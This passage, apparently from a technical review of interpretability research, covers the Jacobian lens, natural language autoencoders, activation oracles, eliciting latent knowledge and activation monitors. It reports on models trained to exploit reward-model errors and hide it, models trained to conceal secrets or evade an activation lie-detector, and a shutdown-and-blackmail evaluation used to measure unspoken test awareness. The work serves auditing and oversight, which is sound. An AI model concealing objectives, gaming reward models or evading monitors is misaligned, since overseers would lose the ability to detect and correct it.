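The last row suggests that the outside part affects the answer mostly by changing the J-space in later layers. The inside part is naturally about a quarter as long as the outside part, but the team rescaled all the changes to the same size in the experiment that produced the 59% and 5%. Those figures show that the J-space directions have far more effect for their size, but they don't compare the two parts at their natural sizes.

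Variance is a poor guide to how much information numbers carry, so it doesn't follow that 90% of what a model represents never appears in its output. Suppose one number in an activation is 10 or −10 depending on a coin flip, and a second is 1 or −1 depending on another flip. Each carries one bit, but the first has 99% of the variance. Small variations can also have large effects. In the middle layers, the next layer's neurons amplified the J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.

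Information outside the J-space can also enter it when the model needs to report it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with line breaks at a fixed width. When the model continued the passage, it used a count of the line's length to break lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared among the top words from the lens. Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65.

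So the J-space is closer to what the model is ready to output at a given moment than to everything it could output. Even that can hold much more information than one word. Choosing 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 340 bits, 20 times as many as choosing one. The real figure must be far lower, because the top words come in clusters of related words. After the single word "shark", they included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". When the model was given a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words so far were in the top 25 at one or more layers, and only one or two were at any single layer.

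The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name. For example, "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words that a reader has to put together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to phrases by deriving a direction from the text of each candidate phrase and comparing that direction with the activation.

Some content in activations may have no phrase that expresses it. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that there are more possible distinctions between internal states than finite descriptions to express them. The counting is correct, and it holds even for rounded activations if descriptions have a maximum length. But nearly all of those distinctions are arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect a model to use them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether models use any distinctions beyond human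 concepts is an empirical question.

### Outside tests of the lens

Researchers outside Anthropic have had mixed results. One team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to compute the average. The team found the swaps of unspoken steps convincing, but expected the lens to miss some concepts and to report others that weren't there. They recommended using it more to generate hypotheses than to confirm them. Another researcher tested whether a detector built on the lens could identify when a model had silently followed a hint. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a detector that counted words in the transcript, but this lead was smaller than the margin the researcher had set in advance.

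An attempt on GPT-2 failed. The tester measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This counts less against Gurnee and colleagues' lens than it seems to, because their lens is meant to find the steps before the answer, and they had already reported that it is the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

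A second result from the same test is harder to dismiss, because the Jacobian lens is supposed to capture what a model may say later, yet it also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead. Computing the average from 150 prompts instead of 30 made little difference. But neither measure tests for steps that a model computes without outputting them, and models this small may seldom compute such steps. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. How well the method works could depend on model size, which Gurnee and colleagues leave open.

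### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the words relate. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) instead describe an activation in several sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together, one to describe an activation and the other to rebuild it from the description alone.

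The first is the verbalizer. It starts as a copy of the model under study and receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's input vector. It then writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs. The second, called the reconstructor, is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its last activation into an estimate, AR(z). Training reduces the average squared error:

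L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement instead, because picking a word is a discrete choice with no gradient. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

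Nothing in the loss requires the descriptions to be in readable English, or even to be about the activation, so the two models could develop a private code. In early runs that began from plain copies, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE rose. The team therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features a language model would need to predict what came next. The verbalizer then learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting style, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning.

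A description with an FVE as high as 0.8 could still omit everything in the J-space of a model like Sonnet 4.5, where the J-space held at most a tenth of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions on tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation. The descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

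They also tested some descriptions by using edited versions to change the model's activations. They told Claude Opus 4.6 that its reward would be higher for even numbers, then asked for an odd one, and it almost always gave an even one. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the reward, although the model never did. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at one token, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added a scaled-up copy of the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edited description mentioned a penalty for even numbers but no particular answer, so the edit probably changed how the model represented the reward. The set-up is fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

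### False details and how to read around them

NLA descriptions are often wrong about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text did not mention. Such errors are usually related to the text's subject, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training.

The loss explains why training does not remove these errors. If the verbalizer names the same wrong chronicle whenever a text is about Korean records, the reconstructor can learn to use that title to identify the subject. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. They compare this to a model's written reasoning, which can accompany a computation without accurately reporting it. *Train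 the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges the faithfulness of each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give rules for deciding which claims to trust. They read the descriptions for themes rather than details, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens. They check claims about the text against the text itself, and test hypotheses about the model with other methods. In their data, broad claims and recurring claims were more often true, which supports the first two rules. Deleting a true claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

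All of this evidence concerns claims about the text. The rules might work less well for claims such as "the model suspects a trick", which nobody can check in the same way. Neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer reads them all, so it could repeat the same false claim across several of them.

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing addressed some of these problems in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using Qwen3-8B. Their verbalizer received activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a learned summary of the activations at earlier positions. During the last 50 steps of training, they also used a separate language model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, and the new version beat the original on most tests.

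Bazzani and Mossing had to apply the penalty only briefly, because when they applied it throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. One description of a Korean language programme's event began "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training isn't always better. All their test scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less likely to mention how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction continued to improve. They suggest that training may replace details that contribute little to reconstruction with details that contribute more, regardless of which an auditor would find more useful.

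### Asking an activation questions

Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, answer researchers' questions about a model's activations. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and activations from another run, inserted at placeholder positions. Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they know from the original text, then ask it questions whose answers they don't know.

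Questioning an oracle suits someone with a specific hypothesis, but the question can suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model has inferred that the user is Russian may answer yes because that sounds plausible. An NLA explanation that mentions Russian is better evidence because no question prompted it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 points. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, produced an unrelated, made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Their training recipe was minimal, so a better one might reduce both problems.

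*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared oracles and NLAs on the same activations. Readers were somewhat worse at identifying the true account of a model's behaviour from an oracle's answer than from an NLA's description. However, the oracle got one general request with no list of candidates, which is probably not the best way to use it. Their outputs also covered mostly different concepts, so an auditor could benefit from using both.

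An oracle can also learn to leave things out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model has a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and gives hints without saying it. They trained oracles on activations from these copies. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was especially bad at finding "leaf", though they had expected it to be especially good.

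| Model whose activations the oracle was trained on | Secret word recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

These figures are for the copies that showed the effect most clearly. For copies that refused to reveal the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller. Linear probes could still find the missing word inside the oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but was lost before it answered. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present in all the activations during training but was hardly ever the right answer to a question.

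In this case the remedy was simply to use the oracle trained on the original model, which worked better. But the result means that when an oracle's output omits something, this is weak evidence that the activations lack it.

### Does the verbalizer need the activation?

The most serious objection to all these verbalizers is that they may recover the prompt from the activation and guess what the model has computed. For example, a verbalizer that decodes "capital of Austria" from the activation at "river" in "The capital of Austria lies on the river" may write that the model is thinking of Vienna, even if the model has not inferred this. The description would be plausible, and Vienna is Austria's capital, but that knowledge would come from the verbalizer rather than the model.

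*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by giving a language model the original text in place of the activations. On some standard tasks, the activation descriptions seemed to contain nothing that this model couldn't get from the text, so those tasks can't show that a verbalizer reads anything specific to the model under study.

A high FVE doesn't refute the objection. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. One of their NLAs, which received activations from 12 positions, reached about 0.8, so a short quotation was enough for most of that reconstruction. This NLA's descriptions did quote heavily, sharing 11.2 consecutive tokens with the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version.

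Anyone with the prompt and the weights could compute a model's activations, so in one sense the activations contain no privileged information. A verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, and if it recovers the prompt, it could in principle redo the model's work. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the model had already done that work.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a related problem for models that report on their own states. A transformer computes all its outputs from its hidden states, so access to them is little evidence of introspection. Classifying a review as positive also depends on hidden states, but it isn't considered introspection. Singh and colleagues argue that a convincing test must at least use facts about the hidden states that can't be inferred from the input alone.

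Earlier studies asked models to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own hidden states. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict these labels at least as well from the input token vectors. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. The same kind of control would be useful for verbalizers.

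Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that an NLA can't simply copy the prompt, because its descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens and many of the texts are longer. This rules out copying the whole text, but the verbalizer could still quote the end and guess from the gist. Their argument that the verbalizer sees only a single activation seems better, because this should make it harder to draw new conclusions from the whole context. Badger's results support this, since a trained decoder recovered only about 5% of the tokens of a 512-token text from the last activation.

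Bazzani and Mossing provide more direct evidence. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of activations from a few positions in the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried, so the descriptions made information available that the same model could not reliably report from the text. The verbalizer may account for some of this, since training could have made it better at such inferences than the original model. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so using a stronger reader for the text-only baseline would have reversed the result.

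Fine-tuned models are a harder test because the verbalizer doesn't have their new weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers for four original models to twelve fine-tuned copies that hinted at a secret word but never said it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions, although a good guesser might have inferred it from the hints.

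In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated descriptions from the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. If both models read the same text, subtraction should cancel much of what comes from the text and leave mainly what fine-tuning changed. The descriptions still revealed the secret word for most of the models. A verbalizer seems unlikely to be able to do this just by reconstructing the prompt.

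Success with planted words may not carry over to the questions auditors care about most. Karvonen and colleagues (2026, cited by Bazzani and Mossing) tested whether such methods help predict how editing a model's prompt would change its behaviour. None of the methods they tried, including NLAs, did better than reading the transcript.

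## Eliciting what a model knows and does not say

Researchers can test a verbalizer on a planted word because they know the word. The harder case is a model that has worked out something nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named this problem, usually shortened to ELK, and explained it with a story about a diamond.

### The diamond and the two reporters

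An AI operates a vault that contains a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The AI searches for a sequence whose predicted footage people would approve of, and carries it out. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. If a sequence lets a thief take the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of the diamond, people would still approve of the footage. But to predict that footage, the predictor presumably had to compute that the camera would show a picture, so its activations should contain this information.

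An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People label simple cases where they are sure what happened, then rely on the reporter in cases they can't follow. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would answer all the labelled cases correctly. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

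| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The thief takes it and fools the camera | Diamond | No | Yes | No reliable label |

The reporters' answers differ only in the last row, where nobody can supply a reliable label. If people label these cases anyway and get them wrong, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

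Lossless activations don't solve this problem, because they preserve the footage and the actions, which are all that the wrong reporter, the human simulator, needs. The diamond's real location may also be readable from the activations, perhaps even with a linear probe, but the training data gives no basis for choosing that probe over the others that fit the labels.

Better labels reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose a person plans the tampering and then labels the result, so that the labels are right even where an observer would be fooled. A reporter could still match these labels by simulating a very thorough person who checks for every trick that people know. Its answers would be wrong only when the AI used a trick that no person understands, such as one that relies on an unknown fact about transistors. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues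 argue that explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor did.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects any training method that could plausibly fail, even if the failure is unlikely. That is a sensible standard for a guarantee, but it doesn't tell us how often ordinary training would produce the human simulator, which answers as a human would instead of reporting what the model knows.

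### Looking for truth without labels

A reporter trained on human labels might learn to imitate them, and one way to avoid this is to train without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed such a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

CCS starts with yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The model reads both texts, and CCS records an activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed just by recognising the last word. Finally, it trains a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true. Write p₊ for the probability of the "Yes" text and p₋ for that of the "No"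 text. The loss for one question is

L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
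| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows give opposite answers with the same loss. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups but can't tell which group is the true one. For their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also sketch a way to identify the true group without labels.

The tests of CCS covered six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Excluding T0, which had already been trained on most of these datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' answers.

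The result most relevant to ELK came from prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. These lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. Burns and colleagues note that correct answers at the start had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from the model copying the errors while still representing the truth. CCS was robust only when it used the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. When it used the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The researchers did not test models that deceive, because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

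### Other things that are consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the CCS loss has no particular connection to truth. For any property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the question has the property and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof shows only that such a function exists. A linear probe might be unable to compute it from the activations, and training might not find it, so experiments must determine how much the objection matters in practice.

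Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then used CCS probes to read the activations of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them identified the added word perfectly instead. In a second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees and gave her a randomly chosen opinion. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

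These distractions are extreme, and in a model with instruction training the effect was as clear only when the opinion was repeated several times. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe might simply detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text, rather than track her beliefs.

A third experiment avoids that problem. In its prompt, Alice sorts texts by topic. She dislikes capitalism, so she mislabels texts about companies, but she labels the others correctly. She gives no opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values. This is close to the human simulator, since the probe's answers match what a particular person would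 say. Other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic in this experiment.

The consistency requirement may not explain why CCS works when it does. Burns and colleagues also tried ignoring it and using the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. This method was right 70.1% of the time, only 1.1 points less than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods usually make similar predictions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the implicit assumption that once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent difference is truth. This assumption may hold for a clean set of film reviews, but without labels an auditor can't tell whether it holds for a new dataset.

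Requiring consistency with more laws of logic might rule out a representation of bananas, but probably not one of Alice's beliefs. A model that predicts text by many people benefits from representing what they believe, and a sensible person's beliefs follow the same laws of logic as the truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) likewise argues that consistency alone can't identify truth.

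Levinstein and Herrmann also found that probes trained with labels can fail on negated statements. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B to recognise true statements about animals, cities and other subjects, then tested them on new subjects and on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At one late layer, the probes classified 82% of scientific facts correctly but only 37% of negated ones. A probe unaffected by the "not" would score about 18% on the negated statements, so the word seems to have had little effect on these probes. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score to only 57%. More varied training data might fix this failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann expect probes to keep picking up features that match the truth only in the training data.

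### Models trained to err on cue

Testing an ELK method requires a model that gives false answers to questions whose true answers the researchers know. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight models on each of twelve tasks. Each fine-tuned model answers correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and makes a systematic error if it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model calls a sum correct when the prompt mentions Bob and the sum's first digit is one too high.

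The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, where people could plausibly supply the labels, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob. The training data fits two kinds of probe, one that tracks the right answer and one that tracks what the model is about to output. The two come apart only in Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance it recovered:

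recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers sets the floor, an AUC of 0.53 on average, and a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts sets the ceiling, 0.87. The best probe had an AUC of 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap between the two. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training.

| Probe | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
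|---|---|
| Labelled, reading the "yes" and "no" activations together | 75% |
| Labelled, reading the end of the question | 68% |
| CCS, using Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, using all questions | 15% |

CCS did much worse with all the questions, although its main attraction was that it could learn from questions nobody can label. It was also sensitive to prompt format. For Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when all the prompts had the same format but none when the format varied, while the best labelled probe only dropped from 87% to 83%. One advantage of CCS was that it rarely switched to tracking the model's output.

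Probes trained with labels usually tracked the truth in the middle layers, even in Bob's prompts, but in later layers some of them followed the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. This method needs no labels for Bob's questions.

The activations contained more than these probes found. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts reached an AUC of about 0.86, almost the same as on Alice's prompts, so the truth was about as readable when the model was giving false answers. The earlier probes did worse because their training did not identify the right direction to read in Bob's prompts, which is the ELK problem on a small scale.

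This is the best evidence that simple probes can get true answers out of a model that gives false ones, but the experiment was easier than the diamond problem in two ways. The models had practised giving correct answers in Alice's prompts, which may have made the truth unusually easy to read in Bob's. The probes also only had to distinguish the truth from the model's next output, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could distinguish it from a human's mistaken belief.

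Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags unusual activity without trying to recover the right answer. It learned the typical pattern of probe scores across layers on Alice's easy questions, then distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. Searching for the word "Bob" would have worked better in this test, but a real model's errors may not come with such an obvious cue.

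### Models trained to keep a secret

The quirky models give wrong answers, but a model can also use a fact while denying that it knows it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to do this. One gives advice suited to a female user but, when asked, denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers then compared techniques, some that read the models' activations and others that used only text, by how well each helped another language model guess the secret.

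The best technique in all three settings was prefilling, which uses only text. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, perhaps "The user I'm talking to is a", and lets the model finish the sentence. The models had been trained to deny the secret when asked, but apparently not to avoid completing a sentence that revealed it. Cywiński and colleagues' result suggests that anyone who wants to show that activations are needed should compare them with the strongest text-only methods, not just a direct question.

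In one such setting, the secret-word game, Bersia and Gaintseva found that an activation oracle trained on the original model could usually name the word. The models' hints are meant to give the word away, so a good reader might often have guessed it from the text too. But the oracle also did well on the copies trained to give hints when the researchers had them write uninformative text.

Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly, even from replies on unrelated subjects. However, the training and test data contained activations from the same fine-tuned copies, so a probe could succeed by identifying the copy rather than the word, as Bersia and Gaintseva point out.

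None of these models was trained to hide its secret from someone reading its activations. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes an activation readout for knowledge that a model won't reveal, reports that a model can be trained to evade the readout, and recommends combining the readout with other checks.

Models also leave out correct information without being trained to. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B, an Italian model, on 25 facts. When a question assumed a falsehood but asked about something else, as in "How old are the bridges over the Rhine in Vienna?", the model went along with the falsehood for 18 of the facts. Asking for the truth directly drew out more of what the model knew. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted the falsehood for only one to four facts,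 depending on the wording.

In 25 cases where the model repeated a falsehood, the Jacobian lens still ranked the true word highly in the middle and late layers. When Davide and Collovà deleted the lens's direction for the false word, the model gave the right answer in 11 of these cases. Deleting a random direction, or that of an unrelated word, never corrected the answer. Making a false word harder to produce lets the next candidate replace it, so the true answer was often ranked second.

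They also trained a linear probe that recognised true statements with 77% accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction never restored a right answer, so they conclude that the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because there is no reason to expect a model to become more truthful when information about truth is deleted. Adding to that direction, or swapping its value between inputs, would have been a better test.

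### An audit for a hidden objective

A secret word is a single fact, and the auditor knows what kind of fact to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on a harder target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Those researchers first trained it on synthetic documents about a made-up Oxford study, which listed 52 errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and conceal that it was doing so.

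The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It succeeded only if it discovered that the target knew its odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, exploited documented errors in reward models.

According to Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found NLA descriptions of such behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The NLAs didn't help the agents find many more odd habits, but did help them see what the habits had in common.

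Agents that could search all of the training data did better with an NLA. But agents that could search only the first stage, which contained the fake study, did well without one, and adding an NLA gave no benefit. They also did better than the agents that could search everything, which tended to assume that the problem came from later training and to look there.

The audit has a possible flaw, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the target and had therefore learned about the fake study. The word "chocolate" might have triggered that association and led it to output text about reward models, even if the target's activation contained no information about them. The result depended on the layer, which is some evidence against this. The output of an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network included reward-model bias, while the output of one for a layer two-thirds of the way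 up included individual habits but not the underlying idea. If the verbalizer were using only what it had learned in training, the layer shouldn't matter so much. Running the same verbalizer on activations from the original Haiku 3.5 would be a more direct check.

The dependence on layer is also a practical problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor who didn't know the objective wouldn't have that information and might need to train NLAs for several layers, which is expensive.

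The team also extended an earlier set of grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which the old rules had undervalued. This seems fair, but it presumably helped agents with NLAs more than others. Even these agents failed in at least 85% of runs.

In a real audit, an NLA helped the team find a cause that they could confirm in the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language long before the reply began, in one case before the prompt's only apparent clue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne", which suggested that it was guessing the user's native language. The team then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.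 These examples are better evidence than another description would have been, because they don't depend on the NLA.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Safety tests are only informative if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. Recent models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and a model might also suspect one without writing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unwritten suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, generated an NLA description at each, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions did. The judge agreed with the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

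The NLA readings exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports readings of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. The reading was 4% on ordinary coding transcripts and below 1% on conversations from the Claude website. The 4% comes from two transcripts out of 50, both about designing evaluations. The true rate could therefore be from about 0.5% to 14%, so readings just above 5% aren't clearly different from ordinary use.

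Counting a transcript as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test also inflates the percentages. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, 26% of transcripts would count as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the readings are useful for comparing conditions but don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

Nobody can look up what a model believes, so the team used three manipulations that should change the belief in a known direction.

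| Manipulation | Expected effect on the reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare evaluations with real use | Higher in evaluations | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, at most 4% in ordinary use |
| Add or subtract a vector for "this is a test" in the activations | Higher when added, lower when subtracted | As expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewrite prompts to look more like real requests | Lower | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

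These results show that the readings respond to signs of a test, but the verbalizer may be inferring the test from a question's format when the model has not. For example, the judge counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. Rewriting the prompt removes clues from both the verbalizer and the model, so it can't separate the two explanations. Adding the vector shows that the verbalizer can detect a representation of being tested, but not that the model had one before the vector was added. None of the three results shows that any suspicion of being tested changed the model's behavior in the tests.

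A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because a follow-up question lets the model look back over the whole transcript and notice clues it had missed, and because a deceptive model could lie.

The NLA missed much of the model's awareness of being tested in the one evaluation where the model often expressed it. In this evaluation, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, while an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". But over the whole evaluation, the NLA descriptions showed suspicion of a test less often than the model openly stated it.

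Sampling explains part of this, since 50 tokens from a reply of several thousand will often miss the sentence where the model writes that it suspects a test. But the team also found that descriptions of tokens right next to such sentences didn't mention a test. The model evidently had the information, since it had just written it and attention could still retrieve those words. Either the activations at those positions and that layer didn't contain it, or the verbalizer left it out. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test.

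## Monitoring a model by its activations

An auditor can spend hours on one model, but a company that serves millions of conversations has to check each one as it happens. A verbalizer is too slow for that because it writes paragraphs about a single activation. Activation monitors usually use probes instead, which score one chosen behaviour from activations the model already computes.

### Building a monitor

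Developers first have to decide what the monitor should detect. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) targets conversations in which the model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues wanted to detect deception but settled on statements the model believes to be false, because deception usually also involves intent, which is harder to establish.

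To gather examples, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes messages in many tones, lengths and languages. Words such as "minor" or "trivial" could have revealed the label, so they removed messages that a word-counting classifier could label too easily. They tested the probes on other kinds of text, including medical notes and conversations about mental health.

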